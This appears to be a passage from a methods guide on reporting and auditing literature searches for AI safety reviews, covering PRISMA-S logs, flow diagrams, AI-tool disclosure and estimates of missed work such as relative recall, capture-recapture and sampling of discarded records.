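Rethlefsen and colleagues also say that the last search should ideally be less than six months before publication. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished searching for *AI Safety for Everyone* on 1 November 2023 and posted the paper in February 2025, about 15 months later. That is a long gap in this field, but readers can allow for it because the paper gives the search date.

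Few medical reviews report this much. For *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* (2024), Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues randomly sampled 100 reviews that the database MEDLINE had indexed in November 2021. Only 22 (4.9%) of the 453 database searches in those reviews met all six of the PRISMA-S checklist items that the team considered essential. PRISMA-S was ten months old at the time, so many of the reviewers had probably finished searching before they could have read it.

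### The flow diagram

The PRISMA flow diagram shows how many records a search found, how many the reviewers rejected at each stage and how many they kept. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* includes a template for it, along with a 27-item checklist for the whole review. The AI Risk Repository's first search looks like this when laid out as a column of figures:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| From databases | 13,171 |
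| From citation chasing and the first round of expert advice | 4,192 |
| Overlap, presumably duplicates | −75 |
| **Unique records** | **17,288** |
| Left unread under the stopping rule | −9,343 |
| **Screened** | **7,945** |
| Rejected before full reading | −7,854 |
| **Read in full** | **91** |
| Rejected after full reading | −48 |
| **Included** | **43** |

The stopping rule excluded more records than human reviewers did. Without the line reporting this, a reader would assume that somebody had looked at all 17,288 records.

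Reporting the numbers also lets readers check them. The 2026 medical review *Life expectancy and causes of death in classical laminopathic progeroid syndromes* reports assessing 227 documents, excluding 79 and including 171 studies, but 227 minus 79 is 148. The 79 probably includes 23 documents that the team couldn't obtain and so didn't assess, which would explain the difference.

Others need the search strings to repeat a search, even when the report includes a flow diagram. *The case of the disappearing librarians* examined 209 reviews and found a flow diagram in all of them, but only 78% had a reproducible search strategy and 9% had no strategy at all.

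### Reporting the use of AI

PRISMA-S predates the use of large language models to screen papers. In *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (December 2025), Holst, Moenck and colleagues proposed an extension called PRISMA-trAIce for reviews that use AI as a tool. The article's text refers to 14 items, but its table lists 17.

Reviewers who follow it name each tool, its version and its provider, and describe its inputs and outputs. For a language model, they publish the full prompts and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. They also report what share of the answers people checked, how they settled disagreements and how well the tool did in any test. Their flow diagram has separate boxes for records that people excluded and those that AI excluded.

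For the Shallow Review, a reported test would have shown readers which kinds of work the language-model filter tended to leave out.

PRISMA-trAIce was developed less thoroughly than PRISMA-S. Holst and colleagues adapted items from existing AI reporting guidelines, without surveying experts or testing the checklist on users. They argue that a process lasting several years could produce guidance that is out of date by the time it is published. This concern is reasonable, since PRISMA-S came out more than four years after its consensus meeting. PRISMA-trAIce is a good reminder of what to write down, but journals should probably wait for some testing before they require it.

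If the vendor of a tool such as Elicit doesn't disclose the underlying model, the reviewer should log the product, the subscription plan and the date, and note that the model is unknown. If an AI agent wrote its own queries, the reviewer should save the queries as well as the prompt.

### What published searches disclosed

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes its search in detail. The team searched Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein, a service of the legal database HeinOnline, and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened all of these, kept 112 for a closer check and included 86. The team excluded blogs and websites because they wanted to know how academics describe these risks.

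The reviewers published two search strings and explained how they chose between them. The first looked for words such as "systemic" and "risk" anywhere in a record, and the second mostly looked for phrases such as "systemic risk". In May 2024 they screened the titles of up to 200 results per database for each string, newest first, to avoid relying on each database's unknown relevance ranking. About 13% of the first string's results were relevant, compared with 25% of the second's, so they used the second.

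This was a test of precision. A record that contains the phrase "systemic risk" also contains both words, so the first string should find nearly everything the second does, plus papers in which the words are apart. The reviewers may have lost some relevant papers by dropping the first string, and they list missing keywords as a possible limitation.

Oddly, the test covered 78 results from MyHein for the first string and 176 for the second. If those were all the results, MyHein probably processed the strings differently, or the team adapted them. This is why PRISMA-S requires reviewers to report the string for each source as they ran it. The methods section gives a date for the test but not for the final search, and the team promised further documentation in the next version.

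*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) covers methods for testing the safety of AI systems. It is subtitled a systematic literature review, but its table of contents lists no methods section, and neither the introduction nor the conclusion describes a search. The LessWrong announcement, *[Paper] Safety by Measurement*, presents it as a textbook chapter and stresses the effort put into organizing and explaining existing knowledge.

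"Systematic" may refer to how the chapter is organized, which is a reasonable use of the word. But a testing method may exist even if the chapter leaves it out. The chapter uses hyperlinks instead of a reference list, so anyone following its citations will need to extract the links from the file.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added 1,397 papers to the 383 from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, by going through the websites of 35 labs and some individual researchers. They name the labs, give a cut-off date of 9 July 2025 and share their annotated dataset. They left out blog posts because these usually lack useful metadata.

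The table compares these with the reviews and maps from earlier sections. A dash means the point is not established, though the team may well have kept such a record.

| | Search terms or rule | Date | Code, data and candidates | Exclusions | Corrections and known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | 13 queries printed | Covers 1985–2019 | — | Queries adjusted using samples of results | Lists errors caused by the queries |
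| *Understanding AI alignment research* | All of cs.AI; classifier cut-off of 75% | Forum posts: 21 March 2022 | Dataset public | By classifier score | Suspected missing papers and looked for them |
| IAPS | Company sites; arXiv title keywords | Covers January 2022–July 2024 | Data online | By topic | Published a corrected count |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) | Three groups of terms | Finished 1 November 2023 | Dataset public | Off-topic and domain-specific papers | — |
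| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI terms, by institution | Covers January 2020–March 2025 | — | System cards; posts repeating a paper | Reports missing Anthropic and OpenAI papers |
| Slattery and colleagues | String printed in Scopus syntax | 4 April 2024 | Counts by route | Counts by stage | Reports a screening fault and later additions |
| Shallow Review (2025) | Three arXiv phrases; about 120 authors | Covers the year to 30 November 2025 | About 3,300 candidate links stored | By language model, then people | Reports omissions but not which kinds |
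| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | All papers at three conferences | Covers 2019–2026 | Instructions, and reasoning for safety papers | By language model | Estimates missing affiliations |
| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Two strings printed | Test: May 2024 | Counts by stage | Criteria by language and source type | Mentions possible missing keywords |
| Grey and Segerie | No methods section listed | — | — | — | — |
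| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) | List of labs | 9 July 2025 | Dataset, and code for the figures | Criteria stated; no blog posts | Mentions possible selection bias |

Several teams give the period that their review covers, which isn't the same as the date of the search.

Published data also tends to describe the items a team kept, which lets readers check precision. Readers also need the rejected items to find out why a paper is missing.

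### A model search log

The reviewer keeps a search log, adding one entry at the time of each query or browsing session. The searches and numbers in the four example entries below are invented.

| | arXiv query | Forum search | Company site | Semantic tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source and route** | arXiv API | LessWrong plain-text API, `/api/search` | Company A's research index, in a browser | Scry; Claude wrote the SQL and RK checked it |
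| **Query as entered** | `(ti:"reward hacking" OR abs:"reward hacking" OR ti:"specification gaming" OR abs:"specification gaming") AND submittedDate:[202501010000 TO 202512312400]` | `"reward hacking"`, with the quotation marks | None; read the whole list with no topic filter | "A model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its task is graded"; SQL in `scry_03.sql` |
| **Limits** | Up to 2,000 results, sorted by submission date | None in the query; removed other years afterwards | Loaded the list back to 1 January 2025 | 2025 only, applied before ranking; first 100 results |
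| **Date, time (UTC) and searcher** | 5 October 2026, 09:10, RK | 5 October 2026, 09:40, RK | 5 October 2026, 13:00, TM | 6 October 2026, 10:15, RK |
| **Returned** | 412 | 83 | 148 | 100 |
| **Screened and kept** | Read 412, kept 96 | Read 34 from 2025, kept 19 | Read 148 titles, opened 37 items, kept 11 | Read 100, kept 18, of which 3 were new |
| **Saved as** | `arxiv_01.xml` | `lw_01.md` | `company_a_index.html` | `scry_03.csv` |
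| **Notes** | Finds 17 of 20 seed papers | Same search without quotation marks returned 100, so probably cut off | Two items had no date; used archived copies | Last relevant result was number 64; embedding model recorded in the SQL file |

The notes are often the most useful part. Lagisz and colleagues recommend that reviewers report how they tested their search strings, and the arXiv entry does this in one line. The last entry gives the rank of the last relevant result, which helps readers judge whether stopping at 100 was sensible. If that rank had been 98, there would probably have been more relevant results after the first 100.

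A note explaining the choice of search terms, such as "dropped 'alignment' on its own because most results were about genetics", can save the next reviewer a morning's work, although PRISMA-S doesn't require one.

### Which files to deposit

The log should go into a public archive with the files it refers to:

- the raw results of each query, before anyone removes duplicates;
- a list of every candidate, including the rejected ones, with its identifier, the searches that found it and who or what decided on it;
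- the code, in the exact version that produced the results;
- all prompts, with the model's name, version and settings, the date and its answer for each item;
- a dated list of corrections.

Identifiers should include version numbers where they exist, because dates can be misleading. The first arXiv version of *Safety by Measurement* has an arXiv stamp of 8 May 2025 but a title page dated 13 June 2025.

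The corrections matter because old figures stay in circulation, as IAPS's count of 61 papers did.

Because supplements on journal websites sometimes disappear, Rethlefsen and colleagues suggest storing the files in archives such as Zenodo, figshare and the Open Science Framework, which can give them a DOI. They also warn that abstracts are copyrighted and tell reviewers to remove them before sharing files. The full text of forum posts and company pages raises the same problem, so a reviewer can publish the identifiers, titles and decisions and keep the texts private. Publishing a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets the reviewer show later that the private copy is unchanged.

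### When is a full record worth the work?

One objection to documenting a search is that it takes time and most searches will never be repeated. A small team in a fast-moving field might reasonably prefer to use that time to read papers.

Much of the record takes little time to make if the reviewer writes it during the search. At five minutes per entry, a log of 30 searches takes two and a half hours. Reconstructing the log six months later would take longer, and may be impossible for searches of live websites.

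Explaining every rejection is the time-consuming part. The AI Risk Repository's team rejected 7,854 records before full reading and 48 documents after it. Giving a reason for each of the 7,854 records would take about 22 hours at ten seconds each, while explaining the 48 later rejections would take about an hour and a half at two minutes each. A sensible compromise is to record a plain yes or no at the first stage and reasons at the second.

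A full record of the search is worth the work when a conclusion depends on what the search didn't find or on counts that compare companies or years, or when somebody plans to update the review. A reviewer who only wants to disprove a claimed gap in the literature doesn't need one.

A fast review can fit its minimum record into one paragraph, such as this invented one:

> On 5 October 2026 we searched arXiv through its API for `ti:"reward tampering" OR abs:"reward tampering"`, and LessWrong through its search box for `"reward tampering"`, with no date limits. arXiv returned 38 papers and LessWrong returned 61 posts. We read each paper's abstract and each post's opening paragraph and kept 12 items, listed below with their identifiers. We did not search company sites or follow citations.

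Another person could repeat both searches in a few minutes and would know from the last sentence where to look for anything missing. The reviewers should also save the two lists of results, which takes seconds. If they had used an AI tool, they would need to add its name and the prompt.

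## Estimating what a search missed

Even when a log records exactly how a reviewer searched, readers may not know how much relevant work the search missed. The reviewer can't count the missing items directly but can estimate their number, mostly with simple arithmetic on figures the search has already produced.

### Relative recall

The quickest method compares one search with all the searches together:

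```
relative recall = relevant items this search found / relevant items all searches found
```

The estimate depends heavily on which items are in the denominator. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* (Sampson, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) tested three versions of a standard search filter for randomized trials against the 2,014 trials included in 105 Cochrane reviews. MEDLINE held 1,456 of these trials, and the broadest version of the filter retrieved 1,422 of them, or 98%, which measures the filter's performance. A reviewer who used that filter to search only MEDLINE would have found about 70% of all 2,014 trials.

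The gap could easily be wider in AI safety. Suppose an arXiv search string finds 49 of 50 known arXiv papers, and the reviewer also knows of 50 relevant forum posts. The string's relative recall is 98% on arXiv but 49% overall, so the reviewer should report which items were counted.

The narrowest of the three filters found 91% of the MEDLINE trials but missed 23 trials from a single review. A search string that works well for AI safety in general may likewise work poorly for one topic.

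Small seed sets give imprecise estimates of recall. If a search string finds 18 of 20 seeds, its relative recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%. Sampson and colleagues suggest using around 100 known studies, which is realistic for a broad topic but not for a new one.

#### The Repository's 21 documents

The database search for the AI Risk Repository found 21 of the repository's first 43 documents. Citation chasing and expert advice supplied the rest, so the search's relative recall was 49%.

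True recall was probably lower, because the 43 exclude every document that all three routes missed. If there were 20 of those, the search found 21 of 63, or 33%. Sampson and colleagues warn that relative recall can be high even when true recall is close to zero, since all the searches may have missed most of the literature. The Repository's citation chase also began with documents that its database search had found, so both routes would tend to miss a document that had no links to those.

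The team added another 31 documents to the Repository between May 2024 and December 2025, bringing the total to 74. The search on 4 April 2024 could have found only those of the 31 that were already public, so the denominator for relative recall should be 43 plus that number. If ten were public, relative recall was 21/53, or 40%. It must be between 28% (21/74) and 49% (21/43).

Slattery and colleagues have published their list of included documents, so somebody could settle this by looking up 31 dates. They should use the date when each document first appeared, because a journal article from 2025 may have been a preprint in 2023.

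All these figures describe the search and the screening together, because a document that the search returned but nobody read counts as a miss.

#### The company count

The first version of the IAPS count had 61 papers from AI companies and the corrected version had 80. If all 61 are among the 80, the first version included 61/80, or 76%, of the corrected total. The correction notice says that the first version wrongly excluded some relevant papers, which suggests that the team only added papers but doesn't rule out removals. If the team had also removed five papers, the first version would have included 56 of the 80, or 70%. Comparing the two lists by title takes a few minutes and is worth doing before quoting the 76%.

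Even if the lists match, 76% reflects only the papers missed because of the coding error. The corrected version used the same two search routes, so papers that neither route could reach are missing from both totals. Conmy named three DeepMind papers and four other items that he thought were missing. If none of the seven is among the 80, adding the three papers lowers the first version's relative recall to 61/83, or 73%, and adding all seven lowers it to 61/87, or 70%.

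These additions came from one person at one company, who was checking one topic, DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work. He thought the data missed about half of that work. For that topic, his estimate is more relevant than the 76%, although it was only a quick judgement.

### Capture-recapture

Relative recall ignores items that every search missed. Capture-recapture estimates their number from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists invented the method to count animals. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later catch some more. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

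Suppose search A finds 60 relevant items, search B finds 40, and 24 items appear in both. Search A found 24 of B's 40 items, or 60%. If B's items are a fair sample of everything relevant, A also found about 60% of all relevant items, so there are about 100 in total.

In symbols, let *n₁* and *n₂* be the numbers of relevant items that A and B found, *m* the number in both, and *N* the unknown total. The assumption is that A's share of B's items equals its share of all the items:

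```
m / n₂ = n₁ / N

so  N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (60 × 40) / 24 = 100
```

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The two searches found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different items, so about 24 are missing.

The formula is biased when the numbers are small, and it fails completely if the searches have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's correction avoids both problems:

```
N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1
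  = (61 × 41) / 25 − 1
  = 99
```

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, also give the variance, which shows how uncertain the estimate is:

```
Var(N) = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2))
       = (61 × 41 × 36 × 16) / (25² × 26)
       = 88.7
```

The square root of 88.7 is 9.4, and 1.96 times that is about 18. The 95% confidence interval for the total is therefore about 81 to 117, so anywhere from 5 to 41 items could be missing. Reporting only "about 24 missing" makes the method look much more precise than it is.

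#### When both searches favour the same papers

The confidence interval accounts only for random variation and assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find an item that A found than one that A missed. Literature searches often break this assumption, because any search will find a paper with a clear abstract in a well-indexed source more easily than an oddly worded note.

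Suppose 200 relevant items exist, half of them easy to find and half hard. Search A finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and search B finds 70% and 10%. The searches are independent within each group.

| | Exist | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to find** | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| **Hard to find** | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| **Total** | 200 | 100 | 80 | 58 |

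The formula gives 100 × 80 / 58, or about 138 items. The searches found 122 between them, so the reviewer would conclude that about 16 were missing when the true number is 78.

Separate estimates for the two groups help if the reviewer can tell them apart, for example because one consists of papers and the other of forum posts. Here the estimates are 80 × 70 / 56 = 100 and 20 × 10 / 2 = 100, both correct. But the second depends on an overlap of two items. If the overlap had been three by chance, the estimate would have been 67.

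Two collections can overlap because one copied from the other. Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* covers the same companies as the IAPS count and much of the same period, but it isn't an independent second search. He based part of his spreadsheet on the IAPS list, and two of the IAPS team helped him find papers. Any paper he took from their list is in both collections, whether or not his own search would have found it, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated number of missing papers too small.

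Search tools can share material in less obvious ways. An Elicit search and a keyword search of Semantic Scholar make a poor pair because both use the same index.

The opposite mistake is to compare searches that could hardly have found the same works. If an arXiv search finds 60 papers, a forum search finds 40 posts, and only two works appear in both, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives a total of 1,200. But the overlap is small because most works appear in only one of the two places, so it is almost useless for estimating how many the searches missed. The method works only if each search had a reasonable chance of finding every item.

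#### Tests in published reviews

Spoor and colleagues tested the method on articles in the journal *Diabetic Medicine* that seemed to describe randomized controlled trials. They searched MEDLINE for articles from January 1984 to October 1994 and independently searched the journal by hand. Both formulas gave a total of 160 articles (95% confidence interval 158 to 164), so the two searches together had missed about two.

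These conditions were very favourable, because somebody had looked through every issue of the journal and could find articles however badly MEDLINE had indexed them. If one of the two searches is complete, the formula gives the right total even when the other is strongly biased.

A reviewer in AI safety can copy this design on a small scale by reading everything one source published in a short period, such as all Alignment Forum posts from March 2025. If 12 of those posts are relevant and the keyword search found 8 of them, the search's recall for that month was about 67%. The result may not apply to arXiv or to company pages, where people write differently.

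Later tests covered whole reviews, and their results varied more. Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews in surgery*, applied the method to a review of ways to measure the quality of trauma care. They finished with 40 articles out of an estimated 43, which suggests that they missed only about three.

The estimate was less stable at the earlier stage, when the team was choosing articles to read in full. After searching two databases, the team had 174 articles and an estimated total of 186, with a confidence interval of 180 to 194. A third database added 12 articles, which matched the estimated shortfall, but the estimated total then rose to 236, suggesting that another 50 were still missing.

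Stelfox and colleagues suggest that reviewers could stop searching once they have found, say, 80% of the estimated total. By that rule, the team could have stopped after two databases, when they had found 174 of an estimated 186 items (94%). After the third, they had found only 186 of an estimated 236 (79%) and would have had to continue. An 80% target is also too low for a reviewer who wants to report a gap, because the search could still miss one relevant item in five.

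Lane, Dykeman and colleagues used the method on a review in critical care medicine. They had included 38 articles and estimated that 48 existed, which implies a recall of 79%. But the confidence interval for the total ran from 39 to 131, so recall could have been anywhere from 29% to 97%. They also estimated that their initial database search had found 4,462 of 28,839 potentially available articles, or 15%. The useful estimate is the one for items that pass screening, because most articles at the initial stage are irrelevant.

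With three or more searches, researchers usually fit a statistical model to the number of items that each combination of searches found, and use it to estimate how many items all of them missed. The model can allow for pairs of searches that overlap more than expected by chance, but someone has to decide which pairs to include. Rücker and colleagues compared a model they chose by hand with one selected by a program. According to *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics*, the hand-chosen model estimated 82 missing articles for one review and 140 for another, while the program's model estimated 127 and 188. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, but a reviewer could report either estimate without knowing that an equally available model gives the other.

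The reviewers in all these tests could calculate an estimate but couldn't check its accuracy, because the true total was unknown. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) tried the method as a stopping rule and called for more studies to judge how useful it is. When the two searches are likely to favour the same items, as they usually are in this field, it is safest to treat the estimate as the minimum number of missing items.

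### Sampling the discards

A reviewer can carefully read a random sample of the rejected or unread records and use the number of relevant records in it to estimate how many are in the rest.

The Repository's team left 9,343 records unread when they reached their stopping conditions. Suppose someone read a random 300 of them and found nothing relevant. The share of relevant records in the pile might be zero, but it could also be small enough for a sample of 300 to miss them all. If the share is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant records is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

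```
(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
0.0099 × 9,343 = about 93
```

A more exact calculation, which allows for the sample being part of the pile, gives 91, so about 90 relevant records could remain even after a clean sample. A shortcut for clean samples is to divide 3 by the sample size. Here 3/300 gives the same 1%.

The Repository's leftover records almost certainly include fewer than 90 relevant documents, because ASReview had put the most promising records first. The screeners had found 21 relevant documents in roughly 3,800 database records, or about 0.6%. If 1% of the leftovers were relevant, the records ASReview ranked lowest would contain a higher share of relevant documents than the ones it ranked highest, which would require a very bad ranking. A few missed documents are more plausible, since the first model had ranked one key paper thousands of places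 too low. Any others left behind probably also have unusual wording.

Larger samples narrow the range, but slowly. Each row below assumes that the sample contains nothing relevant.

| Records sampled from the 9,343 | Relevant records that could remain (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 26 |
| 3,000 | 7 |

If the sample contains any relevant records, the reviewer should go back to screening. Two relevant records in 300 would suggest about 62 in the whole pile, with a confidence interval from about 8 to over 220. The reviewer could also look for what the two have in common, because a search for similar records may find the others faster than reading in order.

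The same check works on items that a language model rejected. The Shallow Review's stored data contains about 3,300 candidate links, and the team discarded roughly 2,500 of them. If a random sample of 300 discards contained nothing relevant, the full set of discards would contain at most about 25 relevant links. Since the team noticed systematic omissions, a sample would more likely turn up several relevant links, and reading them would show what kinds of work the filter had left out.

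A random sample of 300 records is nearly useless for showing that nobody has worked on a topic. If exactly one of 9,343 records is on the topic, the sample has a 3% chance of including it. Searching all the records for every likely term is a better use of the time.

### The yield of each further search

Reviewers often stop when new searches no longer find much. To do this properly, they need to count only relevant items that earlier searches missed, and record how much reading each search took. *LOCATE*, a study of ways to keep reviews up to date, had a reviewer log every month how many records each approach retrieved and how many of them the review included. The team used these counts to calculate the "number needed to read", the number of records a person has to screen to find one that belongs in the review.

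For the Repository, the number was about 180 for the database search and 190 for the citation chasing and expert advice that followed, so the second stage doubled the collection with almost the same effort per document. Reviewers who see a similar result should keep searching, because a nearly exhausted literature ought to give a much lower yield.

The falling acceptance rate for later suggestions is harder to interpret as a sign of completeness, because new documents were appearing all the time.

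A steady decline in new items per search can give a rough estimate of how many remain. If four searches in a row add 60, 24, 10 and 4 new items, each adds about 40% as many as the one before. Continuing the pattern gives 1.6, then 0.6, and so on, for a total of about three more items. But this predicts only what more searches of the same kind would find. The reviewer's first search of a company site may add 15 items even after a fifth synonym on arXiv has added none.

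So the last search before stopping should be as different as possible from the earlier ones. If those used keywords, it could follow citations or go through known researchers' publications. *Bibliographic search with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) proposes basing the decision to stop on a capture-recapture estimate. This is more formal, but it can also make the search look complete when different searches miss the same work.

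*Modular literature review* describes how a medical team ran 29 additional free-text searches as a final check for what its method had missed. These produced 25 records. Fifteen didn't qualify, two were already in the dataset, and four were in the reference lists of articles the team had found. The team would probably have missed the other four.

The reasons the four records were missed were more useful than the number. One person had rejected an eligible record by mistake. Another record didn't mention its control group, and a third didn't mention the relevant outcomes in its abstract. The team found no reason for the fourth miss. A better search string would not have prevented the first miss, but searching full texts might have prevented the third.

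### Asking experts what is missing

The same team asked an international panel of experts whether their review had missed anything. Most said no, and every study the others suggested was already included. This is good evidence that the review covered the studies specialists remember, but weaker evidence that it covered obscure ones, which searches are most likely to miss.

Experts can also help to measure recall if the reviewer asks them to name relevant work before showing them the list. Sending out a list and asking for omissions, as the Repository's team did, works well for finding documents but can't give a recall figure, because people mention only what isn't on the list. If ten people who haven't seen the list name 40 different papers and the search had found 30 of them, its recall for papers that experts remember is 75%. The reviewer can then send the list and ask what else is missing.

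This figure will usually be too high, because well-known papers are easier to find. Asking each person to include one paper they think few others know would make the test harder and more informative.

Sometimes one reply reveals a whole group of missing papers. One reader noticed that the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* had left out a robustness paper. He said its citations would have put it at the top of the 2019 list by a wide margin, and he used the omission to argue that the database leaned towards large organizations. Missing such a widely cited paper suggests a fault in the method, so the reviewer should look for the cause before adding the paper.

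### Work outside every source searched

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers that grew from 350 starting papers. Its author says the database is biased towards those 350. When he shared it, a reader pointed to interpretability papers that aren't on arXiv or are only partly available there.

None of the calculations above would have revealed that gap. Two arXiv searches could overlap almost perfectly and give an estimate of zero missing papers, because the estimate covers only papers that an arXiv search could find. A sample of arXiv discards contains only arXiv papers. Relative recall leaves out sources that nobody searched, and further arXiv searches can stop finding new papers while another site remains unsearched. Every estimate therefore needs a list of the sources it covers.

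A reviewer can add a missing website to a search, but can't search research that companies haven't published. IAPS calls this a potentially significant limitation of its count. It lists commercial and national security reasons for companies not to publish, as well as mundane ones, such as an employee not wanting to write a paper.

The amount of research that stays private probably differs by topic. IAPS notes that companies can publish work on mechanistic interpretability with relatively little risk, whereas some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep private because it could help attackers. Even if a search finds every public paper, the count may therefore understate work on resisting attacks more than work on interpretability, which could make the former look neglected by comparison.

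IAPS tried to account for unpublished work by considering whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, make it easier to comply with regulation or make its products more useful. If a company has strong reasons to work on a topic and has published nothing, it may well be doing the work privately. This is only an inference from incentives, and the study doesn't quantify it. A reviewer can ask employees, but they may not be free to answer.
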